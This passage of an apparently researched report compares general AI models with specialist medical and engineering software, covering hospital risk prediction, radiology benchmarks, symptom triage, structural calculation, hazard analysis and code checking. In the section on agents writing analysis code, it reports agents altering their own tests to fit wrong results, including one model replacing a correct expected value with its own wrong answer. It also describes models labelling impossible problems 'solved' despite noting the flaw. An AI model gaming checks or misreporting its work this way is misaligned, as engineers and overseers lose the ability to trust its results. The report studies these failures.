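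Lang1's probabilities closely matched the real rates. The researchers could not access GPT-4o's internal probabilities, so they asked it each question ten times and counted the answers. This method can produce only 11 different values, too coarse for an outcome as rare as death in hospital, which affected fewer than 2% of patients. It may also have lowered GPT-4o's score by creating ties between patients.

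GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1 are both old by the standards of late 2026, and the researchers tested Lang1 mainly on their own hospital's records. They also tested it on records from a Boston hospital, where the version tuned on New York patients was only 1.2 points worse at predicting readmission than one tuned on Boston patients. Much of what it learned from the New York patients therefore also applied in Boston.

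*ReMedi* (2026) reports similar weaknesses in general models. In its tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 99.6% of the patients who died but cleared only 0.8% of those who survived. Asking it to reason step by step raised its accuracy on deaths from 49% to 68% but cut its accuracy on readmissions from 63% to 50%. The paper describes all these results as near-random guessing. That is a harsh description of 68% accuracy, but a hospital would have had no way to know in advance which instruction would help with which task.

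A specialized system can be an older statistical method instead of a language model. *ClinicalBench* (2024) compared such methods with small general models on two sets of hospital records. On one set, XGBoost, a standard method that combines many decision trees, predicted length of stay with an F1 score of 68%, while the best general model scored 26%. The gap was much smaller for predicting readmission on the other set, where the best statistical method scored 28% and the best general model scored 25%.

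Computing time for Lang1-1B cost about $180,000 at cloud prices, not counting staff, the work of assembling 180 million notes, or any clinical trial. *Foundation models have yet to demonstrate feasibility, safety, or effectiveness* (2026) says that researchers have published hundreds of machine-learning models for intensive care, but hospitals have used only a handful at the bedside, and even fewer have gone through rigorous trials. Many hospitals that consider a general model for risk prediction would therefore be replacing clinical judgement or a simple score, rather than a specialized model like Lang1.

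### Reading scans and X-rays

General models have improved quickly at reading medical images. Datta, Buchireddygari and colleagues (2025) collected 50 difficult X-rays, CT scans and MRI scans, each with one clear diagnosis, for *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)*. Board-certified radiologists scored 83% and trainees 45%. The best general model, GPT-5, scored 30%, and Claude Opus 4.1 scored 1%. Two months later, the same group reported in *Gemini 3.0 Pro Surpasses Radiology Trainees on Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* that Google's new model had scored 51% through its website and averaged 57% through its API.

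The instructions in that test required the models to name a single diagnosis and express no uncertainty. The group's second version, RadLE 2.0, came out in mid-2026 and allows "I don't know" as an answer. The researchers ran 16 models on its 200 cases. The scoring, as described in The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*, uses a confidence rating from 0 to 4 for each answer. At full confidence, a correct answer earns full points and a wrong one loses the same number, while "I don't know" scores zero.

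The maximum is 2,000 points, or 10 per case. If a model's chance of being right is *p*, a fully confident answer earns on average

10*p* − 10(1 − *p*) = 10(2*p* − 1)

The expected score for an answer is negative when *p*, the probability that it is correct, is below one half, so a model should decline to answer in those cases. A model that diagnoses 120 of the 200 cases correctly with full confidence scores 1,200 if it answers "I don't know" to the other 80, but 1,200 − 800 = 400 if it gives fully confident wrong answers to them.

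Radiologists scored 988.7, and the best model, Claude Fable 5, scored 758. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest accuracy of the models, nearly matching that of the radiologists. Several models would have scored much better if they had declined to answer more often. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 did best on an index of how well a model hands uncertain cases to a human.

The scoring may still be too lenient on confident mistakes, because it counts a wrong diagnosis only as heavily as a right one. If a wrong diagnosis did nine times as much harm as a right one did good, a model should answer only when it is at least 90% likely to be right.

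RadLE 2.0 also provides no evidence that medical training makes a model safer. According to The Decoder, models trained for medical use, like open-weight models, attempted nearly every case and were often wrong with high confidence.

The choice of cases affects how close general models come to radiologists. Morton's *LLMs show improvement over a year on RSNA Case of the Day* describes an August 2025 study in which the best general model matched expert radiologists on teaching cases from the Radiological Society of North America. A month later, GPT-5 scored 30% on RadLE, for which Datta and colleagues deliberately chose hard cases.

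### Specialist models and cleared software

RadLE compares general models with people, not with software that a regulator has cleared. A hospital that already uses such software needs to know whether the general model or the software misses more.

Researchers have tested Harrison.Rad, a specialized model from the company Harrison.ai, alongside general models. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (Mall, Nekrasov and colleagues, 2026) describes the latest version, which was trained on about 6.5 million imaging studies. It reads X-rays and mammograms and drafts the radiologist's report. In a test run by the company itself, it was the only system to reach the passing standard on a mock version of an exam that British radiologists take to qualify. No regulator has cleared Harrison.Rad for clinical use.

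Mall and colleagues also cite an outside study of the previous version, in which radiologists at hospitals in the United States and South Korea compared reports from several models. Every reader preferred Harrison.Rad 1 overall. The study also measured how often each system invented findings:

| System | Type | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Harrison.Rad 1 | Radiology model | 5.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 | General model | 10.8% |
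| MAIRA-2 | Chest X-ray model | 19.3% |
| MedRAX | Language model that calls chest X-ray tools | 53.8% |

The best specialized model, Harrison.Rad 1, beat the general model, which beat the other two specialized models. A hospital would therefore learn little from knowing only that a product is made for radiology. In a separate evaluation with 2,840 ratings, reviewers found 65.4% of Harrison.Rad 1's reports clinically acceptable, compared with 79.6% of reports by radiologists.

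Commercial fracture software is designed for a narrower task. *Comparative accuracy of two commercial AI algorithms for musculoskeletal trauma detection* tested BoneView and RBfracture on 998 emergency X-rays, 413 of which showed a fracture or dislocation. Both products are licensed as support tools in North America and Europe, according to *Application of artificial intelligence in the diagnosis of scaphoid fractures*.

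| | BoneView | RBfracture |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 89.3% | 87.2% |
| Specificity | 88.5% | 89.2% |
| Abnormal X-rays missed | 44 of 413 | 53 of 413 |
| False alarms | 67 of 585 | 63 of 585 |

These rates cannot be compared with RadLE scores because RadLE tests exact diagnosis of unusual cases, while fracture software checks whether a common injury is present. A general model might do much better on fractures than on RadLE, or it might miss hairline breaks that the specialist software would mark.

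A cleared tool's measured sensitivity depends on which cases of disease researchers count. *Diagnostic Performance of Different AI Tools for Chest Radiography* compared two commercial products on 1,707 chest X-rays from patients who also had a CT scan. The CT scans confirmed 3,573 abnormalities, but radiologists could see only 55.4% of them on the X-rays, and the researchers calculated sensitivity using only the visible ones. One product detected more fractures, nodules and fluid around the lungs, while the other raised fewer false alarms, so a hospital also has to weigh missed abnormalities against false alarms.

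A fair comparison would put the same images through a general model and a cleared product, each set up as its users would have it. Public image collections would make this fairly easy. *Benchmarking Multimodal Large Language Models for Cardiopulmonary Findings on Chest Radiographs* (Haupt, Bischoff and colleagues, 2026) used one to test three general models on detecting an enlarged heart and two other findings, with 1,500 images for each. *Performance of Multimodal Large Language Models in Detection and Position Assessment* (Güzel, Özenbaş and Saravi, 2026) tested whether general models could judge the position of tubes and catheters on 4,813 chest X-rays. A manufacturer or hospital could run specialist software on the same sets, although either kind of tool may have been trained on public images.

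Haupt and colleagues balanced their images so that half showed the finding. Sensitivity and specificity from such a test can carry over to a ward where the finding is rarer, but a smaller proportion of alarms will be correct there. About 85% of BoneView's alarms were correct when 41% of X-rays were abnormal. If only 5% were abnormal, about 29% would be correct at the same sensitivity and specificity.

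The same design would suit algorithms that read electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity, and databases that warn of dangerous drug combinations. A test of a drug database would need enough rare interactions to measure how many each tool misses, and enough harmless combinations to measure false alarms. Pharmacists who see too many false alarms may begin to ignore warnings.

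### Advice for the public on when to seek care

Triage means deciding how urgently someone needs care. When members of the public use a chatbot for triage, the result depends only partly on the chatbot's medical knowledge.

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, randomly assigned 1,298 people in the UK to four groups. Three groups each used a general model (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), and the fourth could use whatever they normally would at home, mostly internet search. Each participant read one or two of ten medical scenarios, listed the conditions that might explain the symptoms, and chose one of five actions, from staying at home to calling an ambulance.

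When the researchers gave the full scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases, significantly less often than the control group. They chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%, about the same as the control group.

Information was lost at two points. First, the models mentioned a relevant condition in only 66–73% of cases when talking with participants, often because people had left out important symptoms. In a sample of 30 conversations, 16 began with incomplete information, and the user added more symptoms later in only seven of those. Second, participants often failed to pick the relevant condition from the conversation. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions, about a third of them correct, and participants'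 final lists were hardly more accurate.

Small differences in wording also affected the advice. Two participants sent similar descriptions of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a life-threatening bleed around the brain. One response recommended emergency care, while the other suggested lying down in a dark room.

The three models are now old, and newer ones may ask better follow-up questions, but exam scores would not measure this. Some models scored over 80% on exam questions about the same conditions while their users were right less than 20% of the time. Bean and colleagues also replaced the human participants with language models playing patients. These simulated patients did better than real people, and their results only weakly predicted the human results.

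### The dispute over ChatGPT Health

OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer service for health questions, in January 2026. The following month, Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) reported in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* that it had recommended less urgent care than the patient needed in 52% of emergencies. They wrote 60 case descriptions and collected 960 responses by testing 16 versions of each, varying details such as the patient's race or a relative's reassuring remark.

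The 52% is 33 errors in 64 responses, and all 64 responses were to four descriptions of two conditions. Asthma attacks accounted for 28 of the errors, and diabetic ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acid in the blood, for the other five. In some asthma responses, the service mentioned a warning sign in the patient's blood gases but still recommended seeing a doctor within 24–48 hours. It did not under-triage in any of 128 further responses about strokes, severe allergic reactions and other textbook emergencies.

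The format of the test also affected the results. Ramaswamy and colleagues had told the service to choose one of four letters and not to ask questions. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) gave six general models the same 60 case descriptions, without the variations. On the four emergencies, the models under-triaged 17% of the time with the original instructions and 50% of the time when they received more naturally worded messages and answered in their own words.

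That difference came partly from the scale. It had no level for same-day care, which every under-triaged free-text answer recommended, so the scorers counted those answers as "within 24–48 hours". In a separate asthma case that Fraile Navarro and colleagues devised, the difference was reversed. Gemini 3.1 Pro chose the emergency option in none of 25 runs when it had to answer with a letter, but recommended emergency care in all 25 when it could answer freely.

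Fraile Navarro and colleagues showed that 52% is a poor estimate of how often ChatGPT Health would miss emergencies in general. They did not retest ChatGPT Health, so they did not show that its original errors were harmless. There is stronger evidence that it has trouble with emergencies where the patient still seems fairly well but may soon deteriorate, because its errors clustered in those cases.

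Newer models have also missed serious cases. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* tested three general models on questions about breathing problems and compared their recommendations with preset urgency levels. The table includes its results for high-risk cases, along with earlier AI triage tools reviewed in *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*.

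| System | What researchers tested | Under-triage |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Health | 64 responses to four emergencies | 52% |
| Six general models, original format | 48 responses to the same four emergencies | 17% |
| ChatGPT-5.5 | 50 high-risk respiratory responses | 8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 50 high-risk respiratory responses | 16% |
| Grok 4.1 | 50 high-risk respiratory responses | 22% |
| AI triage tools in primary care | Studies covering various levels of urgency | 2–17% |

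The last row is not directly comparable with the others because its studies used different definitions of under-triage and did not restrict the rate to emergencies. Across all levels of urgency, the three general models under-triaged 5–13% of the respiratory responses. This is within the range for the primary-care tools, so neither kind of tool is clearly better in this comparison.

Specialist triage tools also over-triage, recommending more urgent care than patients need. In one of the reviewed studies, the symptom checker Ada did this in 57.1% of cases, compared with 29% for the tool the researchers were testing. ChatGPT Health over-triaged in 65% of its responses to non-urgent cases, though it sent none of those patients to an emergency department. A tool can reduce missed emergencies by sending more people to hospital, so a low under-triage rate means little unless researchers also report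 over-triage.

None of the studies in the review reported a serious adverse event caused by AI triage. This is mildly reassuring, but the studies were small for detecting rare harm. The 2% figure, for example, came from 581 assessments.

### Task features that favour specialists

Local data gives specialized systems their most secure advantage. More training on internet text will not teach a general model which patients returned to a particular hospital or how local insurers treat claims. The advantage is smaller when the medical literature already describes the pattern, as it does for deaths in hospital, and it may disappear if the hospital tunes a general model on its own records.

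Specialized models that have learned from real outcomes also suit tasks that need calibrated probabilities. General models can state their confidence, but these statements may carry little information. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (2026) reports that 95.6% of the chatbots' confidence ratings were "high", including those for all 23 emergencies that they under-triaged. A clinic that reviewed only the low-confidence answers would have missed those errors. It might be able to correct a model that consistently overstated risks, but it could not correct these ratings afterwards because right and wrong answers were rated almost the same.

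Specialist software has been better at fine visual detail, but this advantage looks less durable. The best score by a general model on the first RadLE cases almost doubled in two months, and general models' accuracy on the second version is close to that of radiologists. Specialist software may keep a lead on common, subtle findings for which its maker has millions of labelled images. Measuring any such lead requires testing both kinds of system on the same images.

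Users of a tool with fixed inputs don't have to decide which information matters. A symptom checker, for example, can show every user a question about chest pain. Participants in Bean and colleagues' study had to decide themselves which symptoms to mention.

Fixed inputs can also keep out irrelevant information. Ramaswamy and colleagues described a 27-year-old who had thought about taking a lot of pills. ChatGPT Health displayed a crisis-line message in all 16 responses to this case, but in none of 16 when the researchers added normal blood test results, which have no bearing on suicide risk. Those results could not affect the score on a suicide-risk questionnaire that has no place to enter them.

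However, a fixed form can omit something important, as IDx-DR did with possible signs of glaucoma. In Ramaswamy and colleagues' test, adding laboratory results, vital signs and examination findings raised overall accuracy from 55% to 78%, mainly by preventing unnecessary visits, but did not improve the handling of emergencies.

### Combining general and specialist models

Developers already combine general and specialized models during training. Mall and colleagues describe ELIXR, which attached a specialist X-ray reader to an existing language model without changing the language model. Lang1 was trained on a mix of hospital notes and internet text, and the internet text did not substantially harm its predictions. Both systems gained general language skills without relying on a general model alone for the medical task.

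Combining finished tools is harder in a hospital. MedRAX, which lets a language model call specialist chest X-ray tools and write up their results, had the highest hallucination rate in the radiology comparison, at 53.8%. This figure alone isn't enough to tell whether the tools, the language model or the connection between them was at fault, but it is a reason not to assume that a general model becomes reliable once it has access to specialist software.

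A general model might be more useful as a second reader of images that specialist software has already checked. The fracture study suggests that a second specialist product adds less than it seems to, because the two products often err on the same images. BoneView made 111 errors and RBfracture 116. If those errors had been independent, both products would have been wrong on about 13 of the 998 X-rays, but their published agreement figure implies that both were wrong on about 67. A general model would be a better check if it erred on different images, but it might fail on the same ones, and each extra reader adds false alarms.

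For patients at home, it would probably be safer for a symptom checker to ask its fixed questions and decide on the level of urgency first. A general model could then explain the result in plain language, without being able to make it less urgent. If patients instead described their symptoms to a chatbot that passed them on, the symptom checker might receive the same incomplete accounts that Bean and colleagues recorded. Developers would still need to test the checker-first arrangement with real patients, since Bean and colleagues found that people often did not act on the correct suggestions they received.

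## Tests in engineering: calculation, hazard analysis and software checking

Engineering answers are often easier to mark than medical ones, because two independent programs can calculate the load at which a beam collapses, whereas physicians may disagree about a treatment plan. Researchers have therefore tested recent general models quite thoroughly on structural calculation. There is less evidence on hazard analysis and software checking, and most of it concerns older models.

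### What a structural solver calculates

Engineers calculated most structures by hand until about 1980 and have mostly used dedicated software since, according to STRUCTURE magazine's *AI vs hand calculations*. Much of this software uses the finite-element method. The program divides a part into small elements, such as bars or blocks, and works out the stiffness of each from its shape and material. It then combines them into one system of equations,

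**K u = f**

where **f** lists the forces at the points where elements meet, **u** lists how far those points move, and **K** is the stiffness of the whole structure. The program solves for **u** and calculates the stress from how much each element has stretched or bent.

Verification shows that a solver handles these equations correctly, but not that **K** and **f** describe the real structure. Suppose a steel beam spans 6 m between two walls and its ends are free to rotate. It carries a strip of floor 5 m wide with a load of 4 kN/m², which makes 20 kN per metre of beam. The largest bending moment, at the middle of the span, is

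M = wL² / 8 = 20 × 6² / 8 = 90 kNm

If the beam's section modulus, which measures how well its shape resists bending, is 400 cm³, the highest stress is 225 MPa. With a second moment of area of 6,000 cm⁴, the beam sags 27 mm. Suppose the limits are 165 MPa and 24 mm. The beam is too weak, but either of two input mistakes would make it pass:

| Input | Largest moment | Stress | Sag | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
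| Correct | 90 kNm | 225 MPa | 27 mm | Fails |
| Ends entered as rigidly fixed | 60 kNm | 150 MPa | 5 mm | Passes |
| Load of 4 kN/m² entered as 4 kN/m | 18 kNm | 45 MPa | 5 mm | Passes |

The solver calculates correctly in all three rows, and a second solver given the same wrong input would return the same result. The two mistakes in the table produce results that look like a sound design, whereas confusing metres with millimetres would produce an absurd result that most engineers would notice.

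People make such mistakes without AI. Building Engineer's *Structural engineer alerts authority to inadequate steel beam designs* describes an engineer who checked applications for house extensions and loft conversions. Some software users had filled in boxes without understanding structural design, and had treated beams as fully restrained (held against buckling sideways) when they were not. A general model could make these mistakes more or less common, depending on how well it interprets the job.

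### Models that answer directly

*A Large Language Model-Empowered Agent for Reliable and Robust Structural Analysis* (2025) found that Llama 3.3 70B understood structural behaviour in general terms, but its calculations were not reliable enough for engineering. The best models have since improved greatly. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (Yang and Wang, 2026) tested general models on mechanics problems given in words and numbers, without drawings, software or internet access. Four models solved all 52 standard problems. On 25 harder problems, which combine effects that textbooks treat separately, scores ranged from 0 to 25, and GPT-6-Astra solved all 25 in each of three runs.

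Yang and Wang also wrote 30 pairs of problems. One problem in each pair was valid, and the other contained a change that made it physically impossible, such as a load greater than the beam could carry. Two independent solvers confirmed every answer. Each model had to label its reply "solved" or "cannot solve", and the prompt did not warn that a problem might be flawed.

| Model | Harder problems solved (of 25) | Impossible problems rejected (of 30) |
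|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 25 | 30 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19 | 7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 16 | 28 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 13 | 3 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0 | 2 |

An engineer who chose between Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 by how well they solved problems would have picked the one that accepted most of the impossible designs.

Three newer models, Claude Fable 5.1, Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5, together failed to reject 12 impossible problems. In 11 of the 12 replies, the model pointed out the flaw, answered a corrected version and still labelled the original "solved". One problem described a beam on a bed that can push up but not pull down. The mechanics implied that the left end would lift by 3.49 mm, but a gauge showed it 2.84 mm lower. Fable 5.1 noted the contradiction and ignored the gauge. On a real site, the gauge might be right and the assumptions about the ground wrong. An engineer who read the whole reply could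 investigate, but software that read only the label would proceed as if the problem had been solved.

The results also changed without an obvious cause. Opus 5 rejected 23, 26 and 29 of the impossible problems in its first three runs, but only 12 in a new run about a day later with the same prompts. Yang and Wang could not tell whether the provider had changed the model or its answers vary that much. Replacing the label "cannot solve" with "flawed", and asking for the type of defect, raised Opus 5's score to 30. However, three of the four retested models solved fewer valid problems after the same change.

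*Calculation and rejection diverge in language models tested at known mechanical limits* (Yang and Wang, 2026), a second study, shows that these failures don't come from poor arithmetic. When asked for a beam's collapse load, Opus 5, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.8 Flash typically came within 0.014% of the right value. Yet when asked for a full analysis of 20 beams loaded beyond collapse, Opus 5 rejected one, Opus 4.8 none and Gemini two. Rounding could excuse accepting the loads that were only slightly over the limit, but others were 10% or 30% over. When asked only whether the beam could carry the load, Opus 5 and Gemini rejected every impossible design in a new set. An engineer using such a model should therefore ask about feasibility separately, before asking for stresses.

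The newest models did much better. Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1-Sol rejected every impossible design in the second study's main tests, including some only 0.01% over the limit, without rejecting any valid ones. For well-described problems of these types, the best general models now calculate about as well as the solvers used to mark their answers. However, a real job usually starts with drawings and a site, and someone still has to define the problem, for example by deciding whether the ends of a beam are fixed.

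### Models that write their own analysis code

A general model can also write a small finite-element program for the job. The engineer can inspect and rerun the code, but it has not had the years of testing that an established solver has.

In *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, Hamdi, Shor and Lejeune (2026) gave 15 models 17 programming tasks, such as calculating how a plate bends or how a structure vibrates. Each model tried each task five times, and its code had to match a reference program on a set of test inputs. When models had to write the code in one go, Claude Fable 5.1 did best, with 87.1% of attempts correct, and the weakest model got 32.9%.

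Six of the models also worked as agents that could run and revise their code. To measure consistency, Hamdi and colleagues estimated the chance that three attempts at a task would all succeed. If *c* of the five attempts were correct, that chance is

C(*c*, 3) / C(5, 3)

where C(*n*, 3) is the number of ways to choose three items from *n*. A model with three correct attempts has a 60% success rate, but only one of the ten possible groups of three contains no failure, so it scores 10%. It is certain to succeed at least once in any three attempts, which helps only if the engineer can tell which attempt was right. Opus 5 succeeded at least once in three attempts 96.5% of the time with a simple set of tools, but succeeded in all three only 77.1% of the time.

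The agents tested their code before submitting it, and Hamdi and colleagues examined 249 cases in which they submitted wrong code anyway. AI judges sorted the weaknesses in the agents' checks, and one case could have several:

| Weakness in the agent's own checks | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Left out relevant shapes, loads or outputs | 73.1% |
| Relied on general properties, such as symmetry | 70.3% |
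| Repeated the code's own mistake in the test | 28.5% |
| Changed the test, or its interpretation, to fit the wrong result | 12.0% |
| Changed the code after the last test | 6.0% |
| Set tolerances too loose to catch real errors | 4.4% |

GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, tested a vibration program only on a perfect cube, and the program failed on a distorted shape. Kimi K3 replaced a correct expected stress value with one that matched its own wrong answer.

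Reliability improved when GPT-6 Astra wrote the code and Fable 5.1 tested it without seeing the source. The chance of three successes in a row was 88.8%, compared with 68.8% for Astra and 79.4% for Fable when each wrote code alone in a single pass. Hamdi and colleagues call this result exploratory, and the pair used more computation than either model alone. Even with the separate tester, about one task in nine would fail at least once in three attempts. An engineer who uses such code instead of an established solver is displacing a verified tool, perhaps without thinking of it that way, because the result still comes from a finite-element program.

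### Models that operate an established solver

In most of the recent research systems, the general model prepares the input and an existing solver does the calculation. This is absorption, and it removes errors in solving the equations but not in setting them up.

*Agentic Large Language Models for Automated Structural Analysis of 3D Frame Systems* (2026) describes a system that turns descriptions of building frames into models for the commercial program SAP2000. Its average accuracy on ten problems was 90%, and it sometimes assigned material properties to the wrong member. SAP2000 would analyse such a frame without reporting an error. Narrowing the language model's role seems to help. In *PDE-Agents* (2026), the language model only fills in parameters for a fixed solver that the developers had already verified. It succeeded 85.4% of the time on the first try and 97.8% after correction. *Human-Enhanced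 Loop Modeling (HELM)* (2026) tested two general AI models on building whole models of concrete bridge barriers in one go, and neither completed any. Dividing the work into stages with checks raised the completion rate to 40%, or 80% with retries.

Specialist simulation agents, which are language models with instructions and helper programs for one solver, may have little advantage over general coding agents. *What Do CAE Simulation Agents Really Need Beyond a Generic Harness?* (Shi and Zhang, 2026) compared general agents' results on simulation tasks with the published scores of specialist agents. On 110 fluid-flow problems for the solver OpenFOAM, the best general agent succeeded on 96.4% and the specialist on 88.2%. On 15 problems for the commercial solver COMSOL, each got five right.

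The comparison favors the general agents, because the specialist scores came from older underlying models and Shi and Zhang ran each test only once. The OpenFOAM problems came from the solver's official tutorials, and the best agent had to read a relevant tutorial first. Without tutorials it scored 80.9%, and an unusual industrial problem may not have one.

Many such tests count a simulation as successful if it runs, even though its answer may be wrong. The COMSOL benchmark counts an answer only if it is within 10% of the correct value. *PDE-Agents* reports that an earlier agent wrote commands that ran 88% of the time on that benchmark, but the best agents got only five of 15 answers right. On the OpenFOAM problems, Shi and Zhang found that success rates differed by about 20 percentage points depending on whether they checked only that a simulation ran or compared its results with a reference.

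The solver can also determine whether a design is acceptable. In *Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework…* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a language model designed beams, trusses and frames. A finite-element solver and a program containing design-code limits then listed any violations for the model to fix. The share of designs that met the limits rose from 56.8% to 98.6%. The starting figure was low partly because 23 of the 44 cases began with members deliberately made too small. The six or so failures in 440 runs were all frames that needed a different layout, and the system marked them as failed.

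*Vibe Building* (2026) found that a language model judged designs poorly when it saw no solver output. It passed 49% of the designs, but only 21% of all designs were both passed and acceptable. When the judgement was based on the solver, every design that passed was acceptable, although that is unsurprising if the same check also defined success. Passing did not guarantee a usable building either. Depending on the system, 43% to 72% of the designs that passed its structural checks broke rules about what builders can construct.

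### Hazard analysis

No solver can compute the right answer to a hazard analysis. In a hazard and operability study (HAZOP), a team goes through the drawings of a chemical plant section by section and asks what would happen with no flow, more pressure, reverse flow and so on. The team records the causes, consequences and safeguards for each deviation. Specialist HAZOP software automates parts of this process and offers guidance, according to Elhosary, Moselhi and Bucur, but the assurance comes mainly from the team's knowledge.

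Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Can large language models automate the HAZOP process without human intervention?*, gave four models, including GPT-4o and Gemini, the same plant drawing and compared their worksheets with one by experts. All four scored above 86% for similarity to the expert worksheet, but only 19–37% of their scenarios were valid. A scenario can be worded much like the experts' and still contain a serious mistake. For example, changing "upstream" to "downstream" in "the valve closes and pressure rises upstream" would put the relief valve in the wrong place.

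Gemini produced the most scenarios, about 34 per worksheet. Even at the highest validity rate in the range, only about 13 of those would be valid, and an expert would have to pick them out. The models also tended to suggest procedural safeguards, such as instructions to operators, rather than a wider range of measures that might include relief valves and automatic shutdowns. The share of valid scenarios does not measure how many of the experts' hazards the models missed, and a missed hazard is more dangerous than an invented one because nobody will review it.

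Other studies support a role for models in the early stages. Fulford, Wilkinson and colleagues (2025), in *AI-assisted HAZOP*, used detailed prompts and worked examples to draft a hazard study of a portable water-production system. *Safety analysis in the era of large language models* applied ChatGPT to systems-theoretic process analysis, a method that looks for unsafe control actions, and tested it on a car's automatic emergency brake and a system for managing electricity demand. ChatGPT alone was not reliable enough, but the study concluded that a carefully designed combination of model and human could outperform experts. These results may understate what current models can do, since models have become much better at direct calculation.

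A fault tree starts with an accident and traces back to the combinations of failures that could cause it, the reverse of a HAZOP. Suppose a reactor loses cooling only if both its pumps fail, and each has a 1 in 100 chance of failing in a year. If the failures are independent, the chance of losing cooling that year is 1 in 10,000. But if the pumps share a power supply that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of failing, the total is about 11 in 10,000. The shared supply is a common-cause failure, a single fault that disables several supposedly independent safeguards. Fault-tree software calculates correctly from whatever tree it is given, so if a general model left out the shared supply, losing cooling would appear 11 times less likely than it is. Published comparisons of general models with expert teams on fault trees seem scarce.

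### Checking safety-relevant software

A static analyser examines a program's source code without running it. Common analysers search for patterns that their rules define as dangerous, such as a database command that includes untrusted text. *Large Language Models Versus Static Code Analysis Tools* (2025) compared three analysers (SonarQube, CodeQL and Snyk Code) with three language models (GPT-4.1, Mistral Large and DeepSeek V3). The language models had F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, of 0.75–0.80, while the analysers scored 0.26–0.55. But DeepSeek V3 had the highest rate of false alarms, and all three language models sometimes reported the wrong line or column. The paper recommends language models for early, broad checks and rule-based tools for final verification.

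These are tests of security flaws, and all three language models are now old. A static analyser's clean report is also limited evidence, because each analyser checks only for what its rules cover. *LLM-CSEC* (2025) ran several analysers on the same AI-written C and C++ code, and they reported different weaknesses. The more recent experiments by Hamdi and colleagues also measured how well models write tests that accept a correct program and reject known faulty ones. GPT-6 Astra did best, with 82.6% of its tests succeeding. Fable 5.1, which scored highest at programming, had a success rate of only 49.9%.

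Even a high detection rate leaves doubt about any particular program. Suppose a checker has a 95% chance of finding each fault, independently of the others. In a program with 40 faults, it will miss two on average, and it has only about a 13% chance (0.95⁴⁰) of finding them all. Engineers can't tell from the detection rate which faults remain, or whether one of them could disable the brakes.

An exhaustive check gives a different kind of assurance because it covers every possible input. A function that takes one 16-bit sensor reading has only 65,536 possible inputs, and a computer can try them all. Two 32-bit readings have about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ combinations, and trying them all would take almost 600 years at a billion per second. Formal verification covers cases like this with a mathematical proof that the program has a stated property for every permitted input, which holds as long as the proof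 is valid and its assumptions are true.

The stated property may still be the wrong one. For example, a proof that a brake controller never divides by zero does not show that it brakes early enough. Proofs also rely on assumptions about the processor and the compiler, which is one reason safety standards require additional evidence.

A general model does not have to be reliable to help with formal verification. It can propose a proof, and a small, well-tested proof checker will reject any mistaken step. If the model also writes the property to be proved, a person needs to confirm that it matches what the engineers meant. When a model instead reads the code and reports no problems, the reliability of that report depends on the model's detection rate.

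### Displacement or absorption

The research systems mostly point towards absorption. OpenFOAM, COMSOL and SAP2000 still solve the equations, and general agents mainly threaten to displace the specialist agents built around these solvers. But researchers design these systems, and a busy engineer may instead type a beam problem into a chat window. The best models can now solve standard problems without a solver, so this shortcut will often give the right answer, which makes it more tempting.

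Surveys don't yet show how often this happens, and the figures below don't separate writing an email from sizing a beam. The National Council of Structural Engineers Associations' *A transformative era survey highlights AI's growing role in structural engineering* reports that almost 30% of respondents to a survey of American structural engineers used AI tools weekly or daily, for tasks including internal administration and design optimization. In neighbouring professions, CIC's *AI adoption reaches tipping point across UK architecture* (2026) reports that the share of British architecture practices using AI for most projects rose from 59% to 74% in a year. RICS's *AI in commercial property and construction report 2026* (2026), based on responses from more than 3,100 surveyors and others, notes that AI features are now part of software that surveyors use daily.

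The Institution of Structural Engineers, Britain's main professional body for structural engineers, discourages replacing specialized systems with general AI models. Its *Calculation models* tells engineers to treat a language model like an inexperienced junior, ask it for methods and references, and work through the calculation themselves. The paper's evidence on arithmetic is weak and out of date, because it is largely an answer ChatGPT gave in June 2025 about its own reliability. Yang and Wang's results are stronger evidence for caution, because several models that calculated accurately still accepted impossible designs.

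The guidance also says that language models "cannot currently be relied upon as independent checkers". For more demanding projects, it tells the checking engineer not to use the same model as the designer, or any tool built on it. Two products with different names may run on the same model and miss the same errors, which would be a common-cause failure in checking. The agents that repeated their own mistakes in their tests are a small-scale example. Hamdi and colleagues followed the same principle when they paired models from two companies, although different models may still misread an ambiguous drawing in the same way.

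Reports of structural safety problems show what such checks need to catch. Collaborative Reporting for Safer Structures (CROSS), a voluntary scheme, has published more than 1,000 reports in 20 years. The Institution of Structural Engineers' *What we're learning from CROSS* describes one about a concrete slab built with less than half the reinforcement it needed. Nobody had checked the computer model with a basic hand calculation. Specialist software can also be wrong. CROSS (2026) published a report about structural analysis software that had incorrect properties for a steel section.

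None of these cases involved a general model, and no CROSS report on an AI-generated calculation seems to be widely known. This is weak evidence of safety because reporting is voluntary, a weak beam may stand for years before it carries its full load, and a checker who finds a wrong support condition may never learn whether a person or a model chose it.

Errors by general models may also be harder to trace. *Safety lessons from CROSS UK reports*, published by the Institution of Civil Engineers, describes a 2016 case in which a building control officer noticed the same calculation error in successive submissions, which led to the discovery of a flaw in the design software. A general model that makes a different mistake each time would not produce this pattern.

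## Who has switched, and what harm has been reported

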